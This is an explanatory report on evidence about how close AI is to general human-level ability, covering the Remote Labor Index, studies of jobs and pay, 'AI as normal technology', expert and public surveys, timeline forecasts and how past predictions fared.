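The Remote Labor Index tests ability at work more directly by giving AI agents entire jobs that clients had paid freelancers to do. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI launched it in October 2025 with 240 projects, including architectural plans, animated advertisements, product designs and data analysis. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Remote Labor Index* that the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took over 100 hours and cost more than $10,000.

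An agent gets the client's instructions and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. The best agent at the launch, Manus, passed six of 240 projects, or 2.5%.

Many people took this as evidence against the excitement about AI. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* emphasised that agents had failed at 97% of real remote work. In June 2026 HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* told personnel managers that the number had "barely moved". That was fair at the time, since the best published success rate was 4.17%, but it was out of date within weeks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives success rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8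 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

Some of the rise came from better equipment. For the new tests, each agent had a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised its work until the work was satisfactory or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the others, because it costs more to run. An employer can buy the same equipment, so the higher rates reasonably measure what AI can do at work, but not how much the models themselves improved.

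Because a project with one serious flaw counts as a complete failure, the automation rate can also be near zero when agents have considerable ability, and it can jump after a moderate improvement. Suppose a project has ten parts, a client will reject it if any part is bad, and failures are independent. An agent that does each part well 70% of the time completes about 3% of projects. At 83% it completes about 16%, and at 95% it completes about 60%. The test measures whether AI can do a job alone, not whether it can help, so the 2.5% rate does not show that agents could do almost nothing useful.

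Even so, 15.8% is far from general competence at remote work, and the test leaves out some of what makes such work difficult. Its designers excluded physical work, projects that require dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as raising a website's search ranking. They also excluded some work that AI may do unusually well, such as writing a website's server code, because evaluators could not easily judge it in a browser.

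In one failed project, a client wanted a bathroom redesigned, with a 3D model and realistic pictures. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. An automated judge would probably have missed this. When the Center for AI Safety tested an automated judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. Tests of office work that rely on AI judges may therefore overstate how much of the work a client would pay for.

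Agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, whereas in METR's measurements of time horizons on software, they did worse on longer tasks. They can finish some digital art that would take a person hours, yet fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. So a forecast of when AI will do a month of programming is weak evidence of when it will do a month of work in another job.

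### Jobs, pay and company accounts

The best-known study of employment records found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, including accounting, journalism, teaching and software development. The researchers compared changes in pay and hours between workers who used chatbots and those who did not, and between workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that did not. In the version published in 2025, they found no significant effect in any of the occupations, and could rule out an average effect above 1%.

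Users said that chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time, or roughly an hour a week. A saving that small is unlikely to change pay or employment much within two years, especially as employees can spend the hour on other tasks or on breaks. The study is strong evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 had not transformed these jobs. It provides no evidence about agents that work alone for hours, because hardly anyone had them at the time.

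Results from the United States are less reassuring for young workers. In August 2025 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analysed records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American firms. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. Comparing workers within the same firm rules out explanations such as trouble at particular companies, but higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring may still have affected junior technical jobs more than others.

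Company leaders mostly report little change. In February 2026 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, but more than four-fifths reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. AlgeriaTech's *The Measurement Problem That Enterprises Are Finally Confronting* cites a PwC survey of 4,454 executives in which 12% said AI had both raised revenue and cut costs, while 56% had seen no benefit. Executives' impressions may be no more accurate than those of METR's programmers, but most executives would probably notice if AI had transformed their own firms.

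By contrast, project postings have fallen on Upwork, one of the largest marketplaces for freelance work, according to figures collected by the Chinese business site Huxiu in *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). In 2025 clients posted fewer projects in 11 of 12 main categories, with falls of 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Upwork's managers have said that AI is reducing demand for contracts of $500 or less.

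Not all the work disappeared. The number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while average income per contract fell by 13%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study produced with Upwork in November 2026, emphasises that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours than other projects. Both findings can be true, since an average can fall and still be comparatively high, but both companies have an interest in emphasising the more favourable one.

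Freelancing may show effects earlier because a client who wants to replace a freelancer with AI only has to stop posting jobs, while an employer has to deal with contracts, notice periods and the employee's other tasks. The figures cannot prove that AI caused the whole decline, which may also reflect a weak market or clients moving to other sites. But they count against the claim that AI has had no visible effect on work. They also show that AI can displace freelancers without matching the quality of their work. The best agent completed under 5% of the Remote Labor Index projects to a professional standard in early 2026, but many clients with $100 to spend were probably content with a passable translation that a chatbot could produce in a minute.

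### AI as a normal technology

The most influential account of why AI's effects would be slow is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The two computer scientists, who also argued that AGI is not a milestone, count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word does not mean unimportant. They reject the idea that AI is something like a new species, with its own aims and the power to remake society by itself. In their view, researchers can improve AI methods quickly, but companies need longer to turn them into dependable products, and people need longer still to change how they work.

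Electricity is the classic example. American factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the order of the work. Electric motors supplied under 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and about half by 1920. An economist looking at productivity figures in 1900 could easily have concluded that the electric motor was a disappointment.

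This scepticism is about effects and timing, and is compatible with very fast progress in AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warned that people who had adopted their view because GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood it. Their thesis never depended on the models being weak, so a much better model would be strong evidence against it only if the model also started to change workplaces much faster than earlier technologies did.

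Kapoor and Narayanan restated the position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They sort opinions about AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its use, and they think too few people take both seriously. For example, enthusiasts say superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and critics answer that new drugs still need years of clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the critics about the trials, but want to ask next whether testing could be made faster.

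Separately, they are sceptical about what AI can currently do. In their tests, agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Better models could overturn this scepticism within months, whereas the speed at which hospitals and law firms change does not depend much on new models. Narayanan and Kapoor's *The newsletter at a glance* lists a June 2026 essay titled "Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t". The second half of that title is a prediction about all future systems, and slow adoption alone could not justify it.

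Narayanan and Kapoor believe there is no level of ability at which AI's effects suddenly appear. If they are right, the absence of dramatic effects is poor evidence that AI lacks a given level of ability. Sceptics often cite *AI as Normal Technology*, but those who treat the missing effects as evidence against AGI have to reject this part of the essay.

### How quickly a general worker would spread

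In December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, who was still fairly sceptical about near-term AGI, argued that people were using slow adoption as an excuse for abilities that AI lacked. He said an AI that was like a human worker on a server would spread through companies very fast, because it could read all of a firm's messages and documents within minutes and the firm could copy it once it was trained. Companies hire people all the time without redesigning the office around each of them, whereas they had to rebuild factories for electric motors because motors could not adapt to the existing layout.

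Slow adoption seems to be some evidence that an AI is not yet a substitute for an employee, because the more general an AI is, the less its users have to change to benefit from it. But adoption may also be slow because a company can hold a human employee responsible, a regulator can license one, and clients may prefer to deal with one. An AI that matched a doctor in every respect would still have to wait for permission to prescribe, and a cautious bank might spend a year deciding whether to let any AI see its customers' accounts.

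Some obstacles to using AI at work look organisational but are faults in the models. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts in a test that involves finding the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That result gives a manager good reason to hesitate before handing over the accounts. Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* adds that the same model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what its user wanted.

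AI companies face fewer of these obstacles, because their staff know the models well and can start using a new one before its release. These companies report that AI now writes most of their code. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, as saying that he removed his code editor after realising he had not used it for weeks. Across GitHub, the main site for sharing code, METR put Claude Code's share of submitted changes at about 4% in February 2026. That figure leaves out other AI tools, but the gap is still large enough to suggest that the models' ability was not the only thing limiting their use.

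AI can write most of the code without doing most of the work, because someone still has to decide what to build and check that it works as intended. But METR estimates a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, and it could be as high as threefold according to Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Even the lower figure would be a far larger effect than any in the national surveys, though Anthropic is not a typical employer.

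### What the economy can reveal about generality

A lack of economic change is stronger evidence against a system's abilities when people have had longer to use it. The Danish records and METR's first trial are therefore almost no evidence about Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026. If models of that quality were cheap and widely available for ten years and office work stayed much the same, it would be very hard to argue that they could do what office workers do.

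Large effects would not prove generality either. The shipping container put huge numbers of dockworkers out of work, though it has no intelligence. A general system could also have little effect if it cost more than the people it might replace. Fable 5's budget of $150 for each freelance project, which did not include the cost of checking the work, was not far below the $200 that the median project had cost.

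How close current systems are to AGI also depends on the definition. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. But he points out that this definition excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. A nurse or a site manager could work alongside such an AGI and spend most of the day as before.

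The claim that little progress has been made is even harder to test from how AI is used at work, because abilities can improve a great deal before they are good enough to change how people work. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the share of freelance projects that the best agent could complete rose more than sixfold, from 2.5% to 15.8%. An employer who needs all of the work done properly would have had good reason to turn down the best agent at either date.

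## What surveys of experts and of the public show

Claims about how near AGI is concern AI that does not exist yet, and many people defer to experts on them. Sceptics most often cite a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, in which 76% of researchers doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

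### What the 76% were asked

According to AAAI (2025), 76% of 475 survey respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey accompanied a report by 24 experienced researchers, including Michael Wooldridge. About 67% of respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and roughly a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America.

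Respondents could choose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those on public perceptions of AI, and 31% those on robots and other AI with a body. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in this range, the 76% figure is based on about 150 to 260 people.

Press reports tended to present the result as a finding about language models. An AFP article in Fortune (2025) said it supported Yann LeCun's view that "just scaling up LLMs" will not lead to human-level AI. That inference is sound, since anyone who doubts that scaling up all current approaches would be enough must also doubt that scaling up one of them would. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, leaves out the word "scaling". A researcher who doubts that scaling is enough might still expect language models to achieve AGI once some new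 component is added.

Respondents in the 76% could still expect AGI soon, because the question mentioned no date and asked about only one route. Suppose a researcher gives scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2035 and thinks that, if scaling fails, there is a 50% chance that a new idea will succeed by then. This researcher would be among the 76% but would put the overall chance of AGI by 2035 at 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%.

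It is also unclear what respondents counted as a current approach. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, just as reasoning models were appearing. A respondent who took scaling to mean making GPT-4 bigger could have answered "very unlikely" and been right, as Chollet was about his puzzles. That answer would not have required any view on what reinforcement learning would add.

Many of the researchers also thought AI was missing symbolic techniques, which work with explicit facts and rules. 62% said these techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. The models that have since settled open problems in mathematics are mostly neural networks, though symbolic proof checkers have helped to verify their work.

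### Every task or every occupation

The best-known source of expert forecasts of when AGI will arrive is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. It is now mainly of historical interest because it predates reasoning models and useful agents, but it is still the best demonstration of how much a question's wording affects the answers.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that put the same idea to different people in two ways. Some gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. Their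 forecasts gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

An occupation is a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too, so full automation cannot come later than high-level machine intelligence. The researchers nevertheless put it about 70 years later, and earlier surveys found similar gaps:

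| Year of survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

One likely cause is that respondents thought about specific jobs before giving a date for all occupations. They had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon probably makes people more cautious than only reading the phrase "every task".

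The content of the definition seems to matter less. In 2019 another team asked researchers about a much easier milestone, which *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) defines as machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The researchers gave this an even chance of happening by 2060, almost the same date that the 2016 group had given for every task. The easier milestone therefore barely changed the forecast, while asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" changed it by seven decades or more.

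The method of averaging also makes the dates unstable. The surveys turn each person's answers into a curve of rising probability, average the curves, and report the year when the average reaches 50%. If six of ten experts are sure that AGI will arrive by 2040 and four are sure that it will not arrive before 2200, the average passes 50% by 2040. If two of the six switch to the later view, the average does not pass 50% until after 2200. Real opinions are less extreme, but a date such as 2116 comes from the flat part of the average curve, where small changes of opinion can move the date by decades.

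Despite these faults, the surveys contain evidence about the claim that little progress has been made. In 2016, the 352 researchers surveyed for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) thought machines able to do every task were about 45 years away. By 2023 the figure was 24 years. If researchers had seen no progress in those seven years, the wait should have stayed at around 45 years or grown. Both surveys worded the question the same way, so wording cannot explain the change, although the later survey reached researchers at more conferences.

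Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in July 2025 that the results of a 2024 round "should be out soon", in a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). In January 2026 the AI Impacts blog listed a reanalysis of the 2023 data and an explanation of the method, but no new results.

### The spread of forecasts in 2026

The closest thing to a current survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since June 2025. Its members include scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. They put more effort into their answers than most survey respondents do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and that participants wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers. The institute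 also surveys superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting geopolitical events.

In April and May 2026, the panel was asked when most of its members would agree that a demanding version of AGI existed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines this as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

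The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does happen by then, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. News reports tend to omit the condition that it happens before 2100. Multiplying the experts' chances by 0.8 to remove that condition gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional chance reaches 50% in around 2057, rather than 2050.

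Other current forecasts give much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, updated its forecasts on 10 November 2026. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. It defines this as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI, even if they were the best in the world. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Sentinel, a group that forecasts global emergencies, also now expects superhuman AI sooner than it did before. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, remains one of the better-known doubters. He gave his latest estimates in a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 27 November.

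| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if it comes this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it comes this century |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | 2040 |
| Ege Erdil | Better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
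| Croxton, on Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

Differences in definition do not explain this spread. The AI Futures Project gives a much earlier date than the panel, even though beating top experts is, if anything, harder than beating the 90th percentile. The panel's date may be somewhat later because its definition requires success in "every" occupation, and AI could take years longer to master psychotherapy or diplomacy than accountancy. But if the AI Futures Project is right about the other occupations, that requirement is unlikely to add two decades.

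The groups disagree mostly about what happens once AI can do AI research, so they could accept every measurement of current models and still make forecasts more than a decade apart. Lifland and colleagues expect each improvement to speed up the next, until machines surpass people at everything else. Erdil has argued that research also needs experiments and computing power, which better software cannot supply, and that doing most of the world's work requires many abilities that no benchmark measures.

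Some of the spread is due to timing. The panel gave its dates before most of the mathematical results of 2026, and some of its short-term forecasts were out of date almost immediately. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks up to 3.4 hours long 80% of the time. METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

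The AI Futures Project's new dates depend heavily on METR's report on Anthropic, which its members give as the biggest reason for the change. METR's estimate of the speedup surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. When they restricted the model to cases that matched METR's estimate, it gave February 2027 as the date for the superhuman researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The forecasters call their analysis of why the model went wrong highly preliminary.

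Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the most alarmed forecasters belong to a small community, and that Anthropic redacted the evidence they would most like to see. When several of them shorten their timelines in the same two weeks after reading the same report, their updates should count as little more than one piece of evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but worries in *Quickly, There's No Time* that some people are going too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%. He also asks why anyone needed METR's report before believing what the companies had been describing for months.

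A group's single date can also hide wide disagreement. In spring 2026 Sentinel listed its forecasters' individual medians as 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. The middle value matches the group date of 2031 that Sentinel later gave up, but one forecaster's median was 19 years later.

### How the dates lengthened and then shortened

Forecasts have moved in both directions since the start of 2025. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, recalls the enthusiasm that followed the first reasoning models, when Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. At the time, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI in July 2031. A year later, their forecast had moved back by more than two years, to November 2033.

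Wiblin gives several reasons for the change of mood. Many people had hoped that training on mathematics and code would make models better at everything else, but models that excelled at competition problems still could not reliably book a flight. Much of the improvement had also come from letting models think for longer before they answered. That took little computing power at first because the starting point was almost zero, but the world did not have enough chips to repeat the increase many times. Models still did not learn on the job. *AI 2027* also added one to two years to its dates after accounting for how improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

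Wiblin was not sure this reasoning was right, because companies had always found something new to scale up when an old method stopped producing gains. By April 2026, forecast dates were already getting earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would choose to keep over its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly earlier dates again. The large changes came in November, when Patel also changed his mind.

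*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows individuals through these swings, so its results can't change simply because different people answered, as group averages can. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland both moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, so the reversal reflected real changes of opinion.

These forecasters moved their dates by years, first one way and then the other, within about 24 months. Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something, but swings this large suggest that any single date is uncertain by at least a few years. Sceptics who cited the lengthening forecasts of late 2025 as a sign that the excitement was over were relying on a mood that lasted only a few months. Treating the forecasts of November 2026 as settled may be the same mistake in the other direction.

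### Who counts as an expert

Only 21% of the researchers contacted for the 2016 survey replied, and about 15% of those contacted for the 2023 survey. If half of the 2023 respondents expected something by a certain date, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%, depending on the views of the 85% who did not reply. The extremes are implausible, but the results are reliable only to the extent that researchers who did not reply hold much the same views as those who did.

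One early survey shows how a sample can fail to represent AI researchers as a whole. Müller and Bostrom surveyed people in 2012 and 2013, and reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) a median date of 2040 to 2050 for AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, examined the sample in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). Of the 170 respondents, only 29 were leading AI researchers, while 72 had attended conferences on AGI, and the AGI group had been the most willing to take part. People who go to AGI conferences are presumably more likely than their colleagues to think AGI is possible.

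The conference group gave a median date of 2040, and the leading researchers gave 2050. That ten-year difference is substantial, but much smaller than the one between "tasks" and "occupations".

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to correct the impression that experts expected superintelligence soon. He wrote to 193 researchers whom the AAAI had honoured as Fellows, and 80 replied. About 68% thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away, and 25% thought it would never come. Etzioni added these together and concluded that over 92% considered it beyond the foreseeable horizon. But "more than 25 years" meant any time after 2041. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had expected human-level AI around 2040 to 2050 and superintelligence within 30 years after that, so most of them could have chosen the same answer. The surveys seemed to contradict each other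 mainly because of how people reported them.

Expertise in AI also differs from expertise in forecasting. Someone who has spent years making image recognition more efficient may never have thought about when a machine could replace a lawyer. The 70-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled opinion before they were asked. Superforecasters have a proven record, but mostly on questions about elections and wars that were resolved within about a year. Neither group has been able to learn from past forecasts about AGI, because nobody can score them yet.

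Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025's developments about as well as people who expected it later, so short-term accuracy does not settle who is right either. People who volunteer for such exercises are not typical. The median forecast among participants in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* was 2030, twenty years earlier than that of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

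AI company staff know the most about unreleased models, but they also have the most to gain. Fortune notes that forecasts like Dario Amodei's, that AGI could come as early as 2026, help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and energy. That is a good reason to discount executives' predictions, but it does not show that they are wrong. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that executives were only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months. University researchers also have an interest, though a weaker one. Few universities can afford the computing power to scale up, so a professor might prefer to believe that the field still needs new ideas.

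### What the public expects

In August 2026 Anthropic put similar questions to its own staff and to the American public. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 1,334 staff responded and that the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults. Of those surveyed, 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

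According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, about a quarter of both Anthropic staff and the public thought that AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. Nine in ten staff expected this by the end of 2027, compared with 38% of the public. The two groups therefore differed mainly in how fast they expected AI to improve, rather than in their view of what it can already do.

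TecnoAndroid argues that if access to better models explained the difference, staff should also have judged present abilities more favourably. This seems right, but staff have also watched one model after another exceed their expectations, which affects how they imagine the next few years. In addition, people who expect little from AI are unlikely to apply to Anthropic, and staff have a financial interest in the company's success. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

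People who use AI tend to expect more of it. Among Americans who regularly use it at work, 56% thought that by 2030 it would manage at least seven of the survey's eight tasks, which ranged from routine emails to the Nobel-level discovery, compared with 28% of those who had never tried it. Among Anthropic's staff, the figure was 96%.

Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public and at most 2% of the staff said that AI would *never* do it. These respondents come closest to denying that AGI is possible. Most Americans accept that AI will eventually do each task, and many experts agree with those who think it will take until after 2030.

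Public opinion may also be changing quickly. In September, Morning Consult repeated the question about a Nobel-level discovery in a survey of 7,613 adults, and the share who expected one by 2030 had risen to 44%. With samples this large, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about two points.

The public's other answers are inconsistent with a belief that AI is making no progress. Anthropic used respondents' answers to calculate how fast they implicitly expected the economy to grow in 2030. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* gives a median of 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff, compared with actual American growth of 2.2% in the previous year. Few people have a considered view about national output, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but growth of 5.4% would be exceptionally fast.

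Independent surveys also find that the public expects slower progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2037 from the public, 2030 from experts and 2028 from superforecasters. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of how much AI would change society by 2040, while the public's estimates hardly changed.

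A decade ago, it was experts who gave the later dates. Walsh found in 2017 that experts typically expected machines to match people across a wide range of skills decades later than non-experts did, though his non-experts were readers of an online article about AI and probably unusually interested in it. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed a more representative sample of 2,000 American adults, who gave a 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028. Experts have since brought their dates forward a long way. The public may have become more cautious after getting to know chatbots and their mistakes, but the surveys' questions differ too much to be sure.

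In March 2025 Elon University in North Carolina reported that 49% of American adults who used language models thought the models were smarter than themselves. Many of these people would presumably still say that AI has not matched humans in general, since a model can be better than someone at answering questions and still be unable to do their job.

### Doubting AI and disliking it

Public pessimism about AI can reflect a belief that it will be powerful, rather than scepticism about its abilities. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and about a thousand AI experts. Only 17% of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 56% of the experts. But 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39% of the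 experts. On jobs, the public attributed more power to AI than the experts did, and disliked it partly for that reason.

In late 2025 the polling company YouGov surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans for Anthropic (2026), and 64% feared that AI would cause job losses. People with that fear must think that AI can do the jobs, or at least that employers will believe it can. According to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*, about 75% rated AI at least as good as people at research. Yet nearly half wanted no AI in their own work, even for the tasks at which they thought it most capable. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about the technology.

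Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Americans expected AI to cause job losses, but workers did not expect their own jobs to disappear. This may be because people know the awkward details of their own work and imagine other people's work as simpler than it is. A similar effect may have influenced the researchers who gave late dates for occupations, once the survey had made them think about particular jobs.

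Large international polls mostly measure how people feel about AI, and only occasionally when they expect it to match humans. In 2025 Pew found that a median of 34% of adults across 25 countries were more concerned than excited about its growing use. The share was about half in the United States and Italy, but 16% in South Korea. The Indian Express' *Anthropic study reveals what users expect from AI and what worries them* describes interviews with 81,000 people in 159 countries, which gave different results. South Koreans were among the more sceptical participants and Brazilians among the more positive, although Pew had found Brazil to be one of the most worried countries. Anthropic's participants had all agreed to be interviewed by its chatbot, so they were not a representative sample of either country. Neither study can show whether people in some countries expect AGI sooner than people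 in others.

### "Most experts" in the House of Lords

On 3 February 2026 the House of Lords discussed when superintelligence would arrive, eight years after its committee had reported "little to no progress" toward AGI. Hansard (2026) records that Lord Leong, answering for the government, said "some experts" believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Within a few minutes, Baroness Berger took him to have said that such AI was expected in the next couple of years, leaving out both "some experts" and "could".

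Lord Ranger of Northwood then gave a sceptical account of expert opinion, saying of "artificial general intelligence—the singularity" that "most experts predict this to happen between 2040 and 2045, if at all."

He did not name a survey, and no major survey supports his claim. The closest match is Müller and Bostrom's range of 2040 to 2050, which was over twelve years old by then and came from a sample full of AGI enthusiasts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also made 2045 famous as the date of the singularity, a point at which technological change becomes too fast for people to follow. Kurzweil's date for AGI, a different and less dramatic event, is 2029.

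If a survey's median were 2043, half of the answers would be earlier and half later. The answers could be spread over a century, so the median would not show that most experts predict a date between 2040 and 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey, held a few months after the debate, implies that the median expert gives AGI only about an 11% chance of arriving in the six years from 2040 to 2045. This rough estimate assumes that the chance rises evenly between the experts' figures for 2039 and 2050.

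Lord Ranger's "if at all" is slightly more accurate, because the same expert gives a 20% chance that AGI will not arrive this century, but the phrase suggests a more general doubt. Lord Leong's "some experts" was accurate in February, and he was the only one of the three who described the state of opinion correctly. Nobody in the chamber questioned Lord Ranger's dates. The minister instead answered his question about how small British AI companies could win government contracts.

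## How earlier sceptical and confident predictions turned out

Nobody can check Lord Ranger's dates until the 2040s, but the dates given in many older predictions about AI have already passed. For sceptics and enthusiasts alike, a prediction counts here only if it named an outcome and a date, or said that some method could never give a machine a particular ability. A list of mistakes that today's models make doesn't count as a prediction, because a critic can publish one without expecting the mistakes to last. Wooldridge's remark that he sees no path to AGI doesn't count either.

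### Simon's twenty years and Hinton's radiologists

In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. This amounted to a forecast of AGI, and by 1985 it had clearly failed. In 1957 he and Allen Newell had made a narrower forecast, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue did beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but in 1997, thirty years later than they had predicted.

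In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose network had started the boom in image recognition, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The ten years have now passed. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 diagnostic radiology training places in 2025. *The New York Times* reported the same year that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

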